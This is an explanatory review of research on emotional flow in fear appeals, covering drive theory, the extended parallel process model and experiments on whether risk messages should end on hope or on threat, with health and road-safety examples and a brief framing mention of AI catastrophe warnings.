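# Emotional flow: the order of fear and hope in messages about risk and AI catastrophe

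## What emotional flow is and the fear-appeal theory behind it

Emotional flow is the change in what an audience feels from the start of a message to its end. A short film about drink-driving may open on a party and close on a funeral, leaving its viewers grieving. A leaflet about bowel cancer may open on the death toll but close on a test that catches the disease early, which gives its readers something to do. Researchers in health communication named emotional flow in 2015, but public health agencies have been deciding for decades whether a warning does more good if it moves from fear to hope, moves from hope to fear, or holds one mood throughout. People who warn of an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a loss of life or control on a comparable scale, face the same choice.

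### Nabi and Green's proposal

Robin Nabi (2015) introduced the term "emotional flow" in *Emotional Flow in Persuasive Health Messages*. She defined it as "the evolution of the emotional experience during exposure to a health message" (quoted in Siegenthaler, Ort and Fahr, 2021, *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing*). Emotional flow requires at least one emotional shift, such as a change from fear to hope. In the same year, Nabi and Melanie Green (2015), in *The Role of a Narrative's Emotional Flow in Promoting Persuasive Outcomes*, extended the idea from health messages to stories in general, where a plot takes its audience through a series of shifts.

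An emotional shift can be a change in valence, from unpleasant to pleasant or the reverse. It can also be a change to another feeling of the same valence, as when fear becomes anger, or a change in the intensity of one feeling, as when unease becomes fright. A message that evokes only fear can therefore have emotional flow. Most experiments study changes in valence. A negative-to-positive message begins unpleasantly and ends pleasantly, commonly moving from fear to hope. A positive-to-negative message does the reverse, for example moving from hope to fear. A single-valence message stays pleasant or unpleasant throughout. The ending emotion is the feeling the message leaves behind.

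Nabi objected to the habit of studying one emotion at a time. Researchers would pick an emotion, overwhelmingly fear, write a message to arouse it, and measure attitudes afterwards. But Dillard and Nabi (2006), in *The Persuasive Influence of Emotion in Cancer Prevention and Detection Messages*, had already pointed to a test of 31 AIDS-prevention fear appeals in which all but one changed more than one emotion. Some researchers then began to measure several emotions together, but they did not record the order in which the emotions occurred. Alam (2018), in *Persuasive Effects of Emotional Flow in Narratives*, similarly notes that most research on stories looked only at the final emotional state. A questionnaire after a film gives one fear score and one hope score, and two films that arouse these emotions in opposite orders can produce the same pair of scores, so the scores can't show whether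 order matters.

Nabi and Green offered several reasons why changes of feeling might persuade people. People may choose a story because they want their mood to change, as when someone in low spirits picks a comedy. During the story, emotional shifts may sustain transportation, or absorption in the story. Afterwards, the feeling may lead people to read more about the topic or tell a friend. According to the summary of the theory in OnFiction's *Do "Emotional Rollercoasters" Make Stories More Persuasive?* (2016), emotional change also takes up mental effort, leaving the audience with less to spare for arguing back. Both 2015 articles are theoretical and propose research agendas rather than reporting data.

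Peinado (2016), in *The Use of Emotional Shifts in Health Messages*, a dissertation that Nabi supervised, adds two older ideas about how strong the last feeling is. The first, excitation transfer, is that bodily arousal fades slowly, so what remains from fear strengthens the next feeling. The second, contrast, is that a pleasant moment seems more pleasant right after an unpleasant one. If either idea is right, hope is stronger after fear than alone, and fear is stronger after hope than alone. The studies Peinado reviewed did not all agree.

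### From drive reduction to the extended parallel process model

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to move people to a recommended action. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley gave an early and influential account of how fear appeals work in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953). They treated fear as a drive, a state of tension that a person wants to end, much like hunger. The message arouses fear and supplies a recommendation. If going over the recommendation in their mind relieves the fear, the relief acts as a reward, and the person becomes more likely to accept the advice and follow it later. If it doesn't, the person finds relief some other way, such as by changing the subject or deciding that the speaker exaggerates, and the relief rewards that avoidance instead.

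In this account, fear has to come first, because if a remedy is presented earlier, there is no fear for it to reduce. The account leaves open how much of the relief should come inside the message and how much should wait until the person has acted.

In studies over the following two decades, fear sometimes helped persuasion and sometimes blocked it, with no clear pattern. In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal proposed that people respond to a frightening message in two separate ways, by controlling the danger and by controlling the fear. Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory (1975) emphasised people's judgements about the threat and their ability to cope with it, and gave the feeling of fear a much smaller role. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, combined these lines of work in the extended parallel process model (EPPM), mainly to explain why fear appeals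 fail.

The model starts with two judgements, which *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes in detail. People first judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they stop there and the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action averts the harm (sunscreen prevents skin cancer), and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action (I can remember to put it on). Later writers on shared dangers add collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed together.

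Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. While efficacy outweighs threat, people engage in danger control, which means they think about the hazard, form an intention and buy the sunscreen. Once threat outweighs efficacy, they switch to fear control. They push the subject out of mind, deny that it is serious or resent the message as manipulation, which makes the fear easier to bear but does not reduce the danger.

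The critical point is where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. Suppose a woman rates both from 0 to 10, and her efficacy stays at 5. A message that raises her sense of threat from 2 to 4 makes her more willing to act, but one that raises it to 7 takes her past the critical point, and she starts to manage her fear. Almost no message would push her past that point if her efficacy were 9, but nearly any alarming message would if it were 1. Witte acknowledged in 1995 that researchers had not yet explored the critical point, so the crossover was then more a theoretical claim than an observation.

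Two of Witte's cases show what goes wrong when either perceived threat or efficacy is missing. In 1988, American officials announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a gas that seeps into homes and causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, so efficacy should have been high, but few people responded because they did not feel at risk. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities told the public that their own countries' reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, on average 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened. The authorities had tried to lower the sense of threat but had said nothing to raise efficacy, such as telling people what they could do.

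The EPPM and drive reduction lead to similar advice for different reasons. Hovland, Janis and Kelley argued that people learn to follow the advice because doing so reduces their fear. Witte argued that fear itself leads people to reject a message, and that they accept it because of what they come to believe about the threat and the remedy. The difference matters for emotional flow because drive reduction implies that a message needs to make people feel better at some point, while the EPPM implies that a remedy delivered in a grim voice should work about as well as one delivered cheerfully, provided that people believe it.

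### The standard fear appeal already runs from fear to hope

Witte describes a typical fear appeal as having two sections, the first raising perceived threat and the second raising perceived efficacy. Emotionally, this is a negative-to-positive message. Siegenthaler and colleagues explain that the threatening information should arouse fear, and the advice that follows may turn that fear into something like hope. Peinado adds that the audience has to accept the advice as a way out. Someone who thinks the remedy is useless will find the message frightening and then irritating.

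The idea that a warning should end on a remedy long predates the term "emotional flow", and most fear-appeal research has used that order without testing the reverse. A finding that fear appeals work better than no message is therefore weak evidence that fear should come first. Witte noted that risk messages often leave out the remedy, and suspected that this explains many of the bad reactions to them. A warning without a remedy is single-valence and negative, and its audience has to judge efficacy from past experience and prior belief.

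### Hope, relief and optimism

In appraisal theory, an emotion comes from a judgement about what a situation means for one's goals. Dillard and Nabi's list of such judgements links fear to a high probability of serious harm, sadness to an irrevocable failure, and happiness to rapid movement toward a goal. The list does not include hope, but the usual account, which owes most to the psychologist Richard Lazarus, is that people feel hope when they want an outcome and judge it possible but uncertain. Relief comes from judging that a danger has passed or a bad outcome has failed to arrive. Optimism is a standing expectation that things will turn out well, so it is closer to a trait than to a reaction. An optimist may feel very little fear during the frightening part of a message.

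These differences affect what a "positive ending" is. A film in which a child is pulled from a burning house and turns out to be fine ends in relief, because the danger has gone. A film that closes by telling parents that an alarm would give their own family time to get out ends in hope, if it works, and the danger is still there. This kind of hope depends on fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* cites an argument by Xu and Lin, drawn from Lazarus, that hope can grow out of fear once somebody offers a remedy such as a vaccine. A study that finds an advantage for endings in relief does not show one for endings in hope, or vice versa.

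### What emotional flow is not

A mixed appeal contains both fear and hope, in any order or at the same time, as when an advertiser puts a joke in the middle of a frightening scene. Emotional flow concerns their order. This distinction mattered when Alam drew on a study of cancer testimonials meant to arouse pleasant and unpleasant feelings, because it was unclear whether viewers had felt them at the same time or one after the other.

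Gain and loss framing is a matter of wording. "Families with a working alarm are more likely to escape" and "families without one are less likely to escape" state much the same fact, the first as a gain and the second as a loss. Either sentence can appear in a calm message or a terrifying one. A message that uses only loss-framed sentences can still move from dread to resolve, so changing the frame does not necessarily change the emotional flow.

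Nabi suggested that emotional flow could guide whole campaigns as well as single messages, but evidence about a two-minute film does not necessarily apply to films shown two months apart. Suppose an agency runs a grim advertisement in January and an encouraging one in March. People may forget the first, talk to each other in between, or see only one of the two, and someone who saw only the March advertisement would not feel a shift in emotion.

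### Four versions of one message

The frightening half of an invented message about house fires might read: "A kitchen fire at night can fill the stairs with smoke in minutes. Smoke does not reliably wake people, and by the time the heat does, the way out may be blocked." The reassuring half might read: "A smoke alarm costs little and takes ten minutes to fit. Put one on each floor, test it every month, and agree on two ways out, so that your family has time to leave together."

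A message with a frightening half and a reassuring half can be tested in four versions: each half alone, and both halves in either order. Peinado used this design for messages about texting while driving, and described the experiment as the first to compare both orders with each half alone. Two earlier studies by Carrera and colleagues had each compared only one order with a negative message.

Suppose a researcher shows each version of the fire message to 100 people and counts how many install an alarm within a month. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

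| Version | Opens on | Ends on | Fitted an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening only | Fear | Fear | 40 |
| Reassuring only | Hope | Hope | 30 |
| Frightening, then reassuring | Fear | Hope | 56 |
| Reassuring, then frightening | Hope | Fear | 50 |

The effect of order is the difference between the two versions that contain both halves. They use the same words, but fear-then-hope scored 56 and hope-then-fear scored 50.

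Measuring the effect of an emotional shift requires all four versions. The two with a shift average 53 and the two without average 35, a difference of 18. Comparing only fear-then-hope (56) with the frightening half alone (40) would not isolate the effect of the shift, because those two versions also end on different feelings.

To measure the effect of the ending emotion, the researcher compares the two versions that end on hope, which average 43, with the two that end on fear, which average 45. Ending on hope does slightly worse in this example, even though the best of the four messages ends on hope. Versions that open on fear average 48 and versions that open on hope average 40, so fear-then-hope beats hope-then-fear because it opens on fear. The order effect is the advantage of ending on hope minus the advantage of opening on hope: (43 − 45) − (40 − 48) = 6.

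An experiment that tests only the two mixed orders can show which one works better, but not whether the opening or the ending made the difference. *Exploring the Sequencing Effects of Fear-Hope Appeals on Promoting MMR Vaccination* has this limit because it compared one fear-then-hope video with one hope-then-fear video. That may be enough for a campaigner who already has both halves of a script and needs only to decide which goes first.

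The halves also differ in information, which is a harder problem. The frightening half leaves out smoke alarms, and the reassuring half leaves out the smoke on the stairs. The 18-point advantage of the shifting versions might therefore come entirely from the extra information rather than from emotion. Under the EPPM, one would even expect the frightening half alone to work well for people who already know about smoke alarms and badly for people who do not.

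One way round this is to keep the facts the same and change the tone. Siegenthaler and colleagues did this with a film of about two minutes on stress at work. Every viewer saw the same threatening first part and then the same advice about sleep, exercise and switching off the phone, but the advice came with frightening music and dark images for some viewers and with joyful music and bright colours for others. The threat always came first, so the film could not test order, but the method would also work for the fire message. The frightening-only version would give the advice about alarms in a grim voice, and the reassuring-only version would describe the smoke in the voice of a firefighter who got everybody out. If the four versions still led to different numbers of alarms, the facts could not be the reason.

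## The view that a warning should end on hope

The most common advice for a warning is to frighten people first and then tell them how to reduce the danger. Public speaking students learn this as the problem-solution format. Shen and Dillard (2014) acknowledge in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* that this order has an obvious appeal, because the moment just after a threat seems a good time to suggest an action that reduces it.

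Almost nobody disputes that a warning needs a remedy. People who think a warning should end on hope also believe that the remedy should come last, that the audience should finish the message feeling hopeful, and that this feeling helps persuade them. Robin Nabi and Jessica Myrick, a communication researcher at Penn State, are among the main advocates of this view.

### From fear to hope to action

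A father might spend a year meaning to buy a smoke alarm. He knows that alarms are cheap and that they work, but on any given day a fire seems unlikely. A leaflet that opened with the price of alarms would offer him a solution to a problem he doesn't think he has, so holders of this view would get his attention by showing him the smoke on the stairs first.

The smoke also frightens him, and he wants relief, as in Hovland, Janis and Kelley's account. Advice that bored him a minute ago now interests him, but it has to reach him before he finds relief some other way, such as by turning the page. Siegenthaler and colleagues add that people with strong unpleasant feelings take in information poorly and may become defensive, and that pleasant feelings can buffer against this.

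Then he reads that an alarm on each floor would give his family time to leave, and his fear turns into hope. If he had read about the alarms first, he would have had nothing to be hopeful about.

Finally, the hope moves him to act. Fear narrows the range of thoughts and actions that come to mind and hope broadens it, according to *Hope and Fear in an Advertisement Context*, which also lists personal and social action plans among the ways to undo fear with hope. Fear would make him think about getting away from the subject, but hope makes him think about where the alarm should go and who could help him fit it. The ending matters because he is still in that hopeful state of mind when he puts the leaflet down.

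Myrick suggests that adding hope to a warning may be more ethical as well as more persuasive. "You don't just want to leave people in a state of fear," she says in Penn State's *Fear and Hoping*, a university news article about her work with Nabi. Nabi compares hope and fear to the carrot and the stick. She thinks that either could work alone, but that the two together may work especially well.

Researchers can test each part of this account separately. If it is right, fear should rise and then fall during the message, and people whose fear falls should be more persuaded. Advice should produce hope, especially in frightened people, and hopeful people should be more willing to act. The same material should be less persuasive in the reverse order.

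### Fear that rises and falls within one message

A single questionnaire after a message can't show how fear rose and fell, or the order in which emotions occurred. Shen and Dillard compare three imaginary people whose fear is measured on a scale from 0 to 4. One is frightened before the message starts and calms down by the end. Another starts calm, becomes frightened and stays that way. A third is frightened at the start, calms down in the middle and is frightened again at the end. If all three peak at 3.25 and report their worst moment, they get the same score.

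When people rate a frightening message afterwards, they seem to report something close to their worst moment. In a 2004 study by the marketing researchers Rossiter and Thornton, one group watched anti-speeding advertisements while turning a dial between tension and relief, which was recorded ten times a second. A separate group gave a single rating afterwards. Those ratings had a correlation of .71 with the peaks on the dial.

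Rossiter and Thornton then tested two of the advertisements on young drivers. In "Trike", children ride tricycles on a driveway until one steers into the road and a speeding driver hits him. Viewers' tension rose and stayed high to the end. In "Pizza", a speeding car hits a pedestrian, a surgeon explains how the speed caused the injury, the accident replays in slow motion and the surgeon recommends driving more slowly. Tension rose and fell twice. Each driver watched one of the advertisements once a week for three weeks and took a simulated driving test that measured the speeds they chose.

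"Pizza" lowered young drivers' chosen speed both at first and after heavy repetition. "Trike" raised it at first and lowered it only after heavy repetition, by less than "Pizza" did. Rossiter and Thornton's explanation was that viewers who have seen the crash before tense up in advance and relax once it is over, so "Trike" becomes a fear-relief advertisement too. The dial readings fit this, since by the second and third viewings tension had begun to fall near the end.

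A Belgian and British experiment supports the view that a warning must not leave its audience frightened. The European Transport Safety Council's article *Belgian-UK study* reports that young drivers who watched a frightening film in virtual reality took more risks afterwards, while those who watched positively framed films took fewer. This is evidence against using fear with no relief, and it gives no support to the idea that people need to be frightened before they will respond to something encouraging.

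Shen and Dillard are also cautious about the "Trike" and "Pizza" experiment. Rossiter and Thornton compared the advertisements with no advertisement, and they never linked individual viewers' tension curves to their choices of speed. The films also differ in more than their curves, since "Pizza" has a surgeon, an explanation and an instruction.

Another experiment on young drivers partly addressed this problem by using two versions of each of four advertisements. Both versions aroused fear, but one then brought relief by clearly recommending, in pictures and words, that drivers slow down, while the other gave only a brief warning. Drivers chose lower speeds after the versions that brought relief, and the largest reduction was among young men who already drove too fast. But the viewers who felt relief had also received fuller advice.

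Many advertisements offer little relief. Algie and Rossiter (2010), in *Fear patterns*, recorded young drivers' moment-to-moment reactions to 12 road-safety commercials and described three patterns: fear followed by relief, fear followed by partial relief, and fear alone. They noted that many road-safety advertisers use shock, which leaves viewers extremely tense.

To find out whether an individual's fear curve predicts persuasion, Shen and Dillard used data from an influenza experiment that Dillard and a colleague had published in 2004. In it, 361 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison spent roughly four minutes reading about the illness and then roughly two reading about a free vaccination at the campus health service. They rated their fear from 0 to 4 before the message, after the part about the illness and after the part about vaccination. Average fear rose from 0.30 to 1.29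 and then fell to 0.54, reversing about three-quarters of the rise.

Shen and Dillard used latent growth curve modelling to estimate how each student's fear changed over time and to test whether the shape of that change predicted attitudes to vaccination. Students whose fear rose and then fell in a clear arch had more favourable attitudes. Shen and Dillard believed this was the first satisfactory test of the idea that falling fear persuades, which Hovland, Janis and Kelley had published 61 years earlier.

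Other results in the same data fit the view less well. The original analysis found that the rise in fear and its peak predicted persuasion substantially better than the fall did. In the new analysis, peak fear still went with a bigger change in students' intention to get vaccinated, independently of the arch. Students who thought the vaccine effective and easy to get had better attitudes. On the hopeful view, those beliefs should also bring fear down, but they did not predict the shape of students' fear, so Shen and Dillard removed that connection from their model.

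The rise and fall of fear also predicted attitudes only among students who were afraid of needles. Among the others, fear of influenza rose and hardly fell. Fear was mild even at its peak, 1.29 on a scale that runs to 4, so the experiment can't show how advice affects people terrified by a message.

Later experiments have found the same arch, in which fear rises and then falls. In *Fear Responses to Threat Appeals* (Dillard, Li and colleagues, 2017), 418 people received a message about bowel-cancer screening, and those whose fear followed this arch were more inclined to have a colonoscopy. The beliefs that one might get the disease and that screening is effective (response efficacy) affected this inclination through the arch, but the beliefs that the disease is severe and that one could go through with the screening (self-efficacy) did not. So of the two kinds of efficacy, only response efficacy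 worked as the view requires.

In *Threat appeals and persuasion*, fear that rose and then fell predicted a greater change in people's intention to floss, while fear that stayed flatter did not. Warning labels for smokers gave a similar result, and there the rise and fall was also associated with fewer defensive reactions. *Dynamic Fear in Fear Appeals* (2024), a survey about ground-level ozone in China, found that people whose fear fell were more likely to protect themselves and less likely to deny the message.

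Together these studies make a good case that a message should reduce fear before it ends. But they measured fear, not hope. A person whose fear has dropped may feel relieved, calm or bored, so the studies don't show that hope in particular is responsible for the effect, as this view claims.

### Where the hope comes from

*Hope in the Depths of Despair* (Kim and Han, 2021) tested the role of hope in an online experiment about HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause genital warts. Participants read first about the infection and the warts, then about how well the vaccine works. Those who perceived more efficacy felt more hope, and this link was stronger among people who perceived a greater threat. Hope predicted their intention to protect themselves. It also accounted for the effect of perceived efficacy on that intention, especially when perceived threat was high.

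Kim and Han describe this as a multiplicative model. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that hope equals perceived threat times perceived efficacy, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If a person rates the threat at 2 and their perceived efficacy rises from 3 to 4, their hope rises from 6 to 8, a gain of 2. The same rise in efficacy takes a person who rates the threat at 8 from 24 to 32, a gain of 8. The same sentence about the vaccine therefore gives the second person four times as much additional hope. If perceived threat is zero, good news about the vaccine produces no hope.

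This explains why holders of the view want fear and hope in one message, but it is hard to reconcile with the EPPM. If hope is literally threat multiplied by efficacy, someone who rates the threat at 8 and efficacy at 3 has more hope (24) than someone who rates them at 4 and 5 (20). Under the EPPM, the first person should be well past the critical point and suppressing fear. The two theories agree when people have a lot of faith in the remedy but conflict when they have little. Multiplication is probably too simple when efficacy is low, since a frightened person with no usable remedy seems unlikely to feel hope.

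Researchers told people about an invented infectious disease similar to COVID-19. Those who feared the virus more also felt more hope about the vaccine. Telling people that the vaccine was highly effective against severe illness strengthened their belief in it, which raised their intention to get vaccinated, partly by making them more hopeful.

In *Uplifting Fear Appeals*, Nabi and Myrick (2019) used two existing sets of data on sun safety to test whether hope predicts action beyond what beliefs already explain. In one, 341 people aged 17 to 72 read an article about skin cancer on a page that looked like the medical website WebMD. The article had sections on how likely people are to get the disease and how severe it is, and a last section on what prevents it and how well. Afterwards the readers rated how hopeful, optimistic and encouraged they felt.

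In the other study, 382 undergraduates watched a video about melanoma, and 367 of them answered a follow-up survey a week later. According to Penn State, hope played a part in getting the students to take sun-safety measures, and they were still taking them a week later.

In both sets of data, the relation between hope and people's intentions depended on their self-efficacy, meaning how capable they felt of protecting their skin. Hope also predicted intentions on its own, but less consistently. These results held after Nabi and Myrick controlled for the four beliefs in the EPPM: severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy. This suggests that hope is more than the feeling of believing that sunscreen works, because otherwise it should have predicted nothing once the analysis included that belief.

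None of this shows that hope caused the intentions. Nabi and Myrick did not randomly assign people to feel hopeful. Someone who already wears sunscreen has reason to feel encouraged by an article that recommends it, and would also report intending to wear it next summer. Kim and Han's analysis has a similar weakness in its last step, from hope to intention. In the news article about her work with Nabi, Myrick says researchers have little empirical understanding of how moving from a scare to its solution might turn fear into hope.

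Everyone in the HPV and skin-cancer studies also saw the threat before the remedy, or at least no one reports a version that began with the remedy. Readers of the WebMD-style page might have been just as hopeful at the end if the section on sunscreen had come first.

### The same material in two orders

*Exploring the Sequencing Effects of Fear-Hope Appeals on Promoting MMR Vaccination* compared two videos about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, one moving from fear to hope and the other from hope to fear. Each of 386 people watched one of them. Those who watched the fear-then-hope video expressed stronger intentions to engage in activism afterwards. The fear and hope people felt at different points in the videos statistically accounted for this difference. This is the most direct evidence for the view, because the study varied the order of the emotions, which is what the view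 is about.

The advantage appeared only among people who saw the issue as highly relevant. It also concerned activism, which is different from having a child vaccinated. Activism may be the better measure for a campaign that wants supporters, but not for a clinic.

A further problem, reported in a note to the article, is that people who watched the fear-then-hope video thought measles was more serious than people who watched the other one did (p = .010). If the videos had no real effect on this belief, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The difference was small, with the choice of video accounting for 1.7% of the variation in the answers. The researchers asked each person one question about each of the four EPPM beliefs. The two groups did not differ in how likely they thought they were to catch measles, how well they thought the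 vaccine works, or how able they felt to protect themselves.

The two videos may have differed in something besides order, such as a cut or an image that made measles look worse in one of them, and that difference might explain the additional activism. It may also be that people take measles more seriously when they see the illness before any reassurance. In that case order mattered, but the benefit may have come from opening on fear rather than from ending on hope.

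People who hold this view can fairly reply that the mediation result supports them. Hope, measured during the video, helped to account for the difference in activism, even though both groups had the same beliefs about the vaccine. That would fit Nabi and Myrick's finding that hope adds something to belief. But this kind of mediation can't rule out that seeing measles as more serious produced both the stronger feelings and the activism.

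### A shift recorded second by second

Siegenthaler and colleagues kept the order the same in their film about stress at work and varied only the tone of the advice, which was grim for some viewers and joyful for others. Viewers moved a slider on a tablet between 0 (unpleasant) and 100 (pleasant) as they watched, and the tablet recorded the slider's position every second. Most said the slider did not disrupt their viewing. The film ran in a commercial break during a health programme, to make the setting more like ordinary television.

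The participants were 252 people at a Swiss university, nearly all students, with an average age of 23. The main analysis covers 222 of them because some answers were missing. The researchers made five versions of the ending, meant to arouse hope, pride, fear, anger or disgust. They counted the hope and pride endings as a shift to positive valence and the other three as no shift. The comparison is therefore between pleasant and unpleasant endings, and a viewer in the pleasant group may have felt pride but no hope.

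The films affected people's feelings as intended. Between the threat and the advice, viewers of the joyful versions moved the slider up by an average of 14.5 points, while viewers of the grim versions moved it up by 2.4. The small rise in the grim group slightly supports the view, since advice seems to make people feel a little better even when it is set to frightening music.

Feeling better did not, on the whole, make people believe more in the advice. It did so only among those who reported a lot of stress in their own lives. The relation is a simple formula. For each additional step in the felt shift (one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ), belief in the advice changed by about

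0.06 + 0.19 × (a person's stress score minus the average stress score)

on a five-point scale. For someone of average stress the change is 0.06, too small to tell from zero. For someone 0.55 points above average it is about 0.17, which the researchers could distinguish from zero. For someone 0.65 points below average it is slightly negative, about −0.06, and again too small to tell from zero.

Viewers who believed the advice more also intended more strongly to follow it, by 0.71 points for each point of belief. Among highly stressed viewers, a joyful ending raised the felt shift by 0.76 of a standard deviation, and each standard deviation added 0.17 to belief. The researchers multiplied these three numbers to estimate the ending's effect on intention through the felt shift and belief, which was about 0.09 of a point on a five-point scale. That effect is small but probably real, since its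 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.17.

The version of the film people watched had no direct effect on their intentions. Across the whole sample, the version was almost uncorrelated with both intentions (.05) and belief in the advice (−.02). Siegenthaler and colleagues had expected no direct effect because they theorized that messages work through what people feel and come to believe. But a campaigner who showed the joyful film to everyone would see very little benefit.

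It is also unclear whether the shift in feeling caused the belief or the belief caused the shift, because the researchers randomly assigned the films but not the feelings. A stressed viewer who thinks "I could silence my phone in the evening" may push the slider up because the advice sounds workable, in which case the belief came before the pleasant feeling. Siegenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure arousal. They also mention earlier work in which people put more mental effort into an advertisement after pleasant material than after unpleasant material, which would be a reason to doubt that fear should come first.

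### People to whom the danger already matters

The MMR and work-stress experiments had different topics, films and outcomes, but both found the benefit only in part of the audience. In the MMR experiment it was people who found the issue highly relevant, and in the work-stress experiment it was people with a lot of stress. Siegenthaler and colleagues had predicted the limit they found, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

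People who hold this view can treat the two limits as support for it. If hope grows out of fear, and fear requires feeling at risk, then people who don't feel at risk should feel little of either, and the order shouldn't matter to them. Kim and Han's finding that efficacy produced more hope in people who perceived a greater threat fits this. And if a pleasant ending keeps viewers from becoming defensive, it should help highly stressed viewers most.

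But this reading makes the view much narrower. The threat was supposed to get the attention of the father with no smoke alarm and make him interested. In the two experiments, the threat does not seem to have interested people who started out indifferent, or at least not enough for the ending to matter. Ending on hope helped people who were already concerned, and they are often not the people a warning most needs to reach.

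Who sees the message also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people see a film and 300 of them find the issue highly relevant. Among those 300, fear-then-hope persuades 60% and hope-then-fear persuades 50%. Either order persuades 20% of the other 700. The fear-then-hope film therefore persuades 320 people and the hope-then-fear film 290. The advantage is 10 points among the concerned but only 3 points overall, so a campaign that tested its films on the general public could easily miss it. The advantage would be diluted in the same way with any similar figures.

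The advice to end a warning on hope is best supported for audiences that already feel the danger, such as parents during a measles outbreak or employees close to burning out. A more hopeful ending would probably have done little for the American radon campaign, whose audience did not feel at risk. Neither experiment shows that the ending of a message helps convince people they are in danger.

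## The view that a warning should end on the threat

A hopeful ending seems to help people who already feel in danger. Some campaigners and researchers worry that it harms everyone else by relieving the discomfort that might have made them act, so they would rather end on the threat. The climate activist Greta Thunberg took this view at the World Economic Forum in 2019, when she told delegates that she did not want their hope and would prefer them to panic.

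A warning can end on the threat and still include the remedy. A leaflet could begin with what smoke alarms cost and how to fit one, and end by describing smoke on the stairs. Its readers would get the same facts as in the usual order, but they would finish it frightened.

Few writers argue specifically that a warning should end on the threat. McQueen (2018), in *The Wages of Fear*, argues that fear can be a rational and powerful response to climate change, and that appeals to hope may fail to motivate people. But she is asking whether to frighten people at all, and someone who agreed with her could still put the remedy last. The case for putting the threat last rests mainly on theories about attention, one experiment on texting while driving, and a few experiments on climate messages.

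### Why an unresolved threat might persuade

The simplest argument is that the last emotion a message evokes is the one that stays with people. Suppose the father without a smoke alarm reads a leaflet on the train and walks past a hardware shop an hour later. If the leaflet left him uneasy, the shop may remind him of the smoke, and he has more reason to stop than if it had reassured him.

A reader may also think harder about a leaflet that leaves him uneasy. Peinado cites the communication researcher Annie Lang, who suggested that people process unpleasant material more carefully because overlooking a danger can be disastrous. Nabi proposed in 1999 that fear makes people study a message closely if they expect it to tell them how to avoid the danger and nothing has reassured them yet. A cheerful ending reassures the reader, so he can stop thinking. But under Nabi's proposal, a reader who expects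 no help also has little reason to keep thinking.

People who are still uneasy may talk to somebody about it. In studies that Peinado reviewed, between 88% and 96% of participants told another person about an emotional experience. People were about equally likely to share pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but they seem to share the unpleasant ones to get information or make sense of what happened. The father, for example, might ask his wife whether they should buy an alarm.

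Drive theory can support this view as well as the view that a warning should end on hope. Hovland, Janis and Kelley thought that relief from fear reinforces whatever brings it about. If the father's fear fades while he reads about alarms, he may feel that he has dealt with the matter. If it lasts until he has installed an alarm, the relief reinforces that action. But he may first find relief some other way, such as by deciding that the leaflet exaggerates.

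The last argument is about complacency. Troy (2025), in *Can you picture it*, describes two worries that climate communicators have to weigh. Messages that only threaten may leave people feeling helpless, but people who lose sight of the threat may feel falsely secure. Those who want to end on the threat think the second worry is more serious.

### Four videos about texting at the wheel

Peinado ran the most detailed test of endings, although she had not set out to study them. She recruited 409 students aged 18 to 26. Of these, 77% were women, and about three-quarters said they texted while driving at least occasionally. She randomly assigned 339 students to watch one of four videos and 70 to watch none.

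The four videos were made from two clips. In the crash clip, a young woman answers a text while driving and has a frightening crash, set to tense music. In the safe clip, a young woman gets a text and pulls over to answer it, set to uplifting music. One video showed only the crash clip and another showed only the safe clip. The other two showed both clips in opposite orders, joined by a line that presented them as alternative choices.

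Peinado expected the two shift videos, which contained both clips, to be more persuasive than the single-valence videos. They aroused more emotion overall (an average of 2.50 against 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 7), and people reported thinking about them more deeply (4.92 against 4.62), but they did no better at changing attitudes, self-efficacy or intentions. She also expected the ending emotion to be stronger after a shift, as excitation transfer and contrast would both predict, but it was weaker (2.58 against 2.86).

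The ending made more difference than the shift. The table gives Peinado's results for each group. Attitudes, self-efficacy (confidence in being able to leave the phone alone) and intentions to avoid texting are on scales from 1 to 7. A lower attitude score means stronger opposition to texting while driving, while higher scores are better on the other two. The last column shows how many people talked about the video, or about texting while driving, in the following week.

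| Video | Attitude to texting | Self-efficacy | Intention to avoid texting | Talked within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only | 2.00 | 5.69 | 5.42 | 42% |
| Safe only | 2.20 | 5.49 | 5.43 | 26% |
| Crash, then safe | 2.32 | 5.37 | 5.33 | 27% |
| Safe, then crash | 2.16 | 5.57 | 5.43 | 41% |
| No video | 2.19 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 30% |

People whose video ended on the crash clip had an average attitude score of 2.08, compared with 2.26 for those whose video ended on the safe clip. Their self-efficacy score was 5.63, compared with 5.42. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .03) after Peinado adjusted for traits such as gender and past texting. The two groups' intentions did not differ.

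Dividing each gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size of about 0.19 for attitudes (0.18 ÷ 0.94) and 0.15 for self-efficacy (0.21 ÷ 1.40). Both are small. With an effect of 0.19, a randomly chosen person who saw the crash last would be more opposed to texting than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 55 times in 100.

The four versions also separate the effect of the opening from that of the ending. The two videos that opened on the crash averaged 2.16 for attitude and the two that opened on the safe clip averaged 2.18, so the opening made almost no difference. Ending on the crash improved the score by 0.18. The video that ran from safe to crash therefore beat the reverse order by 0.16, almost entirely because of its ending.

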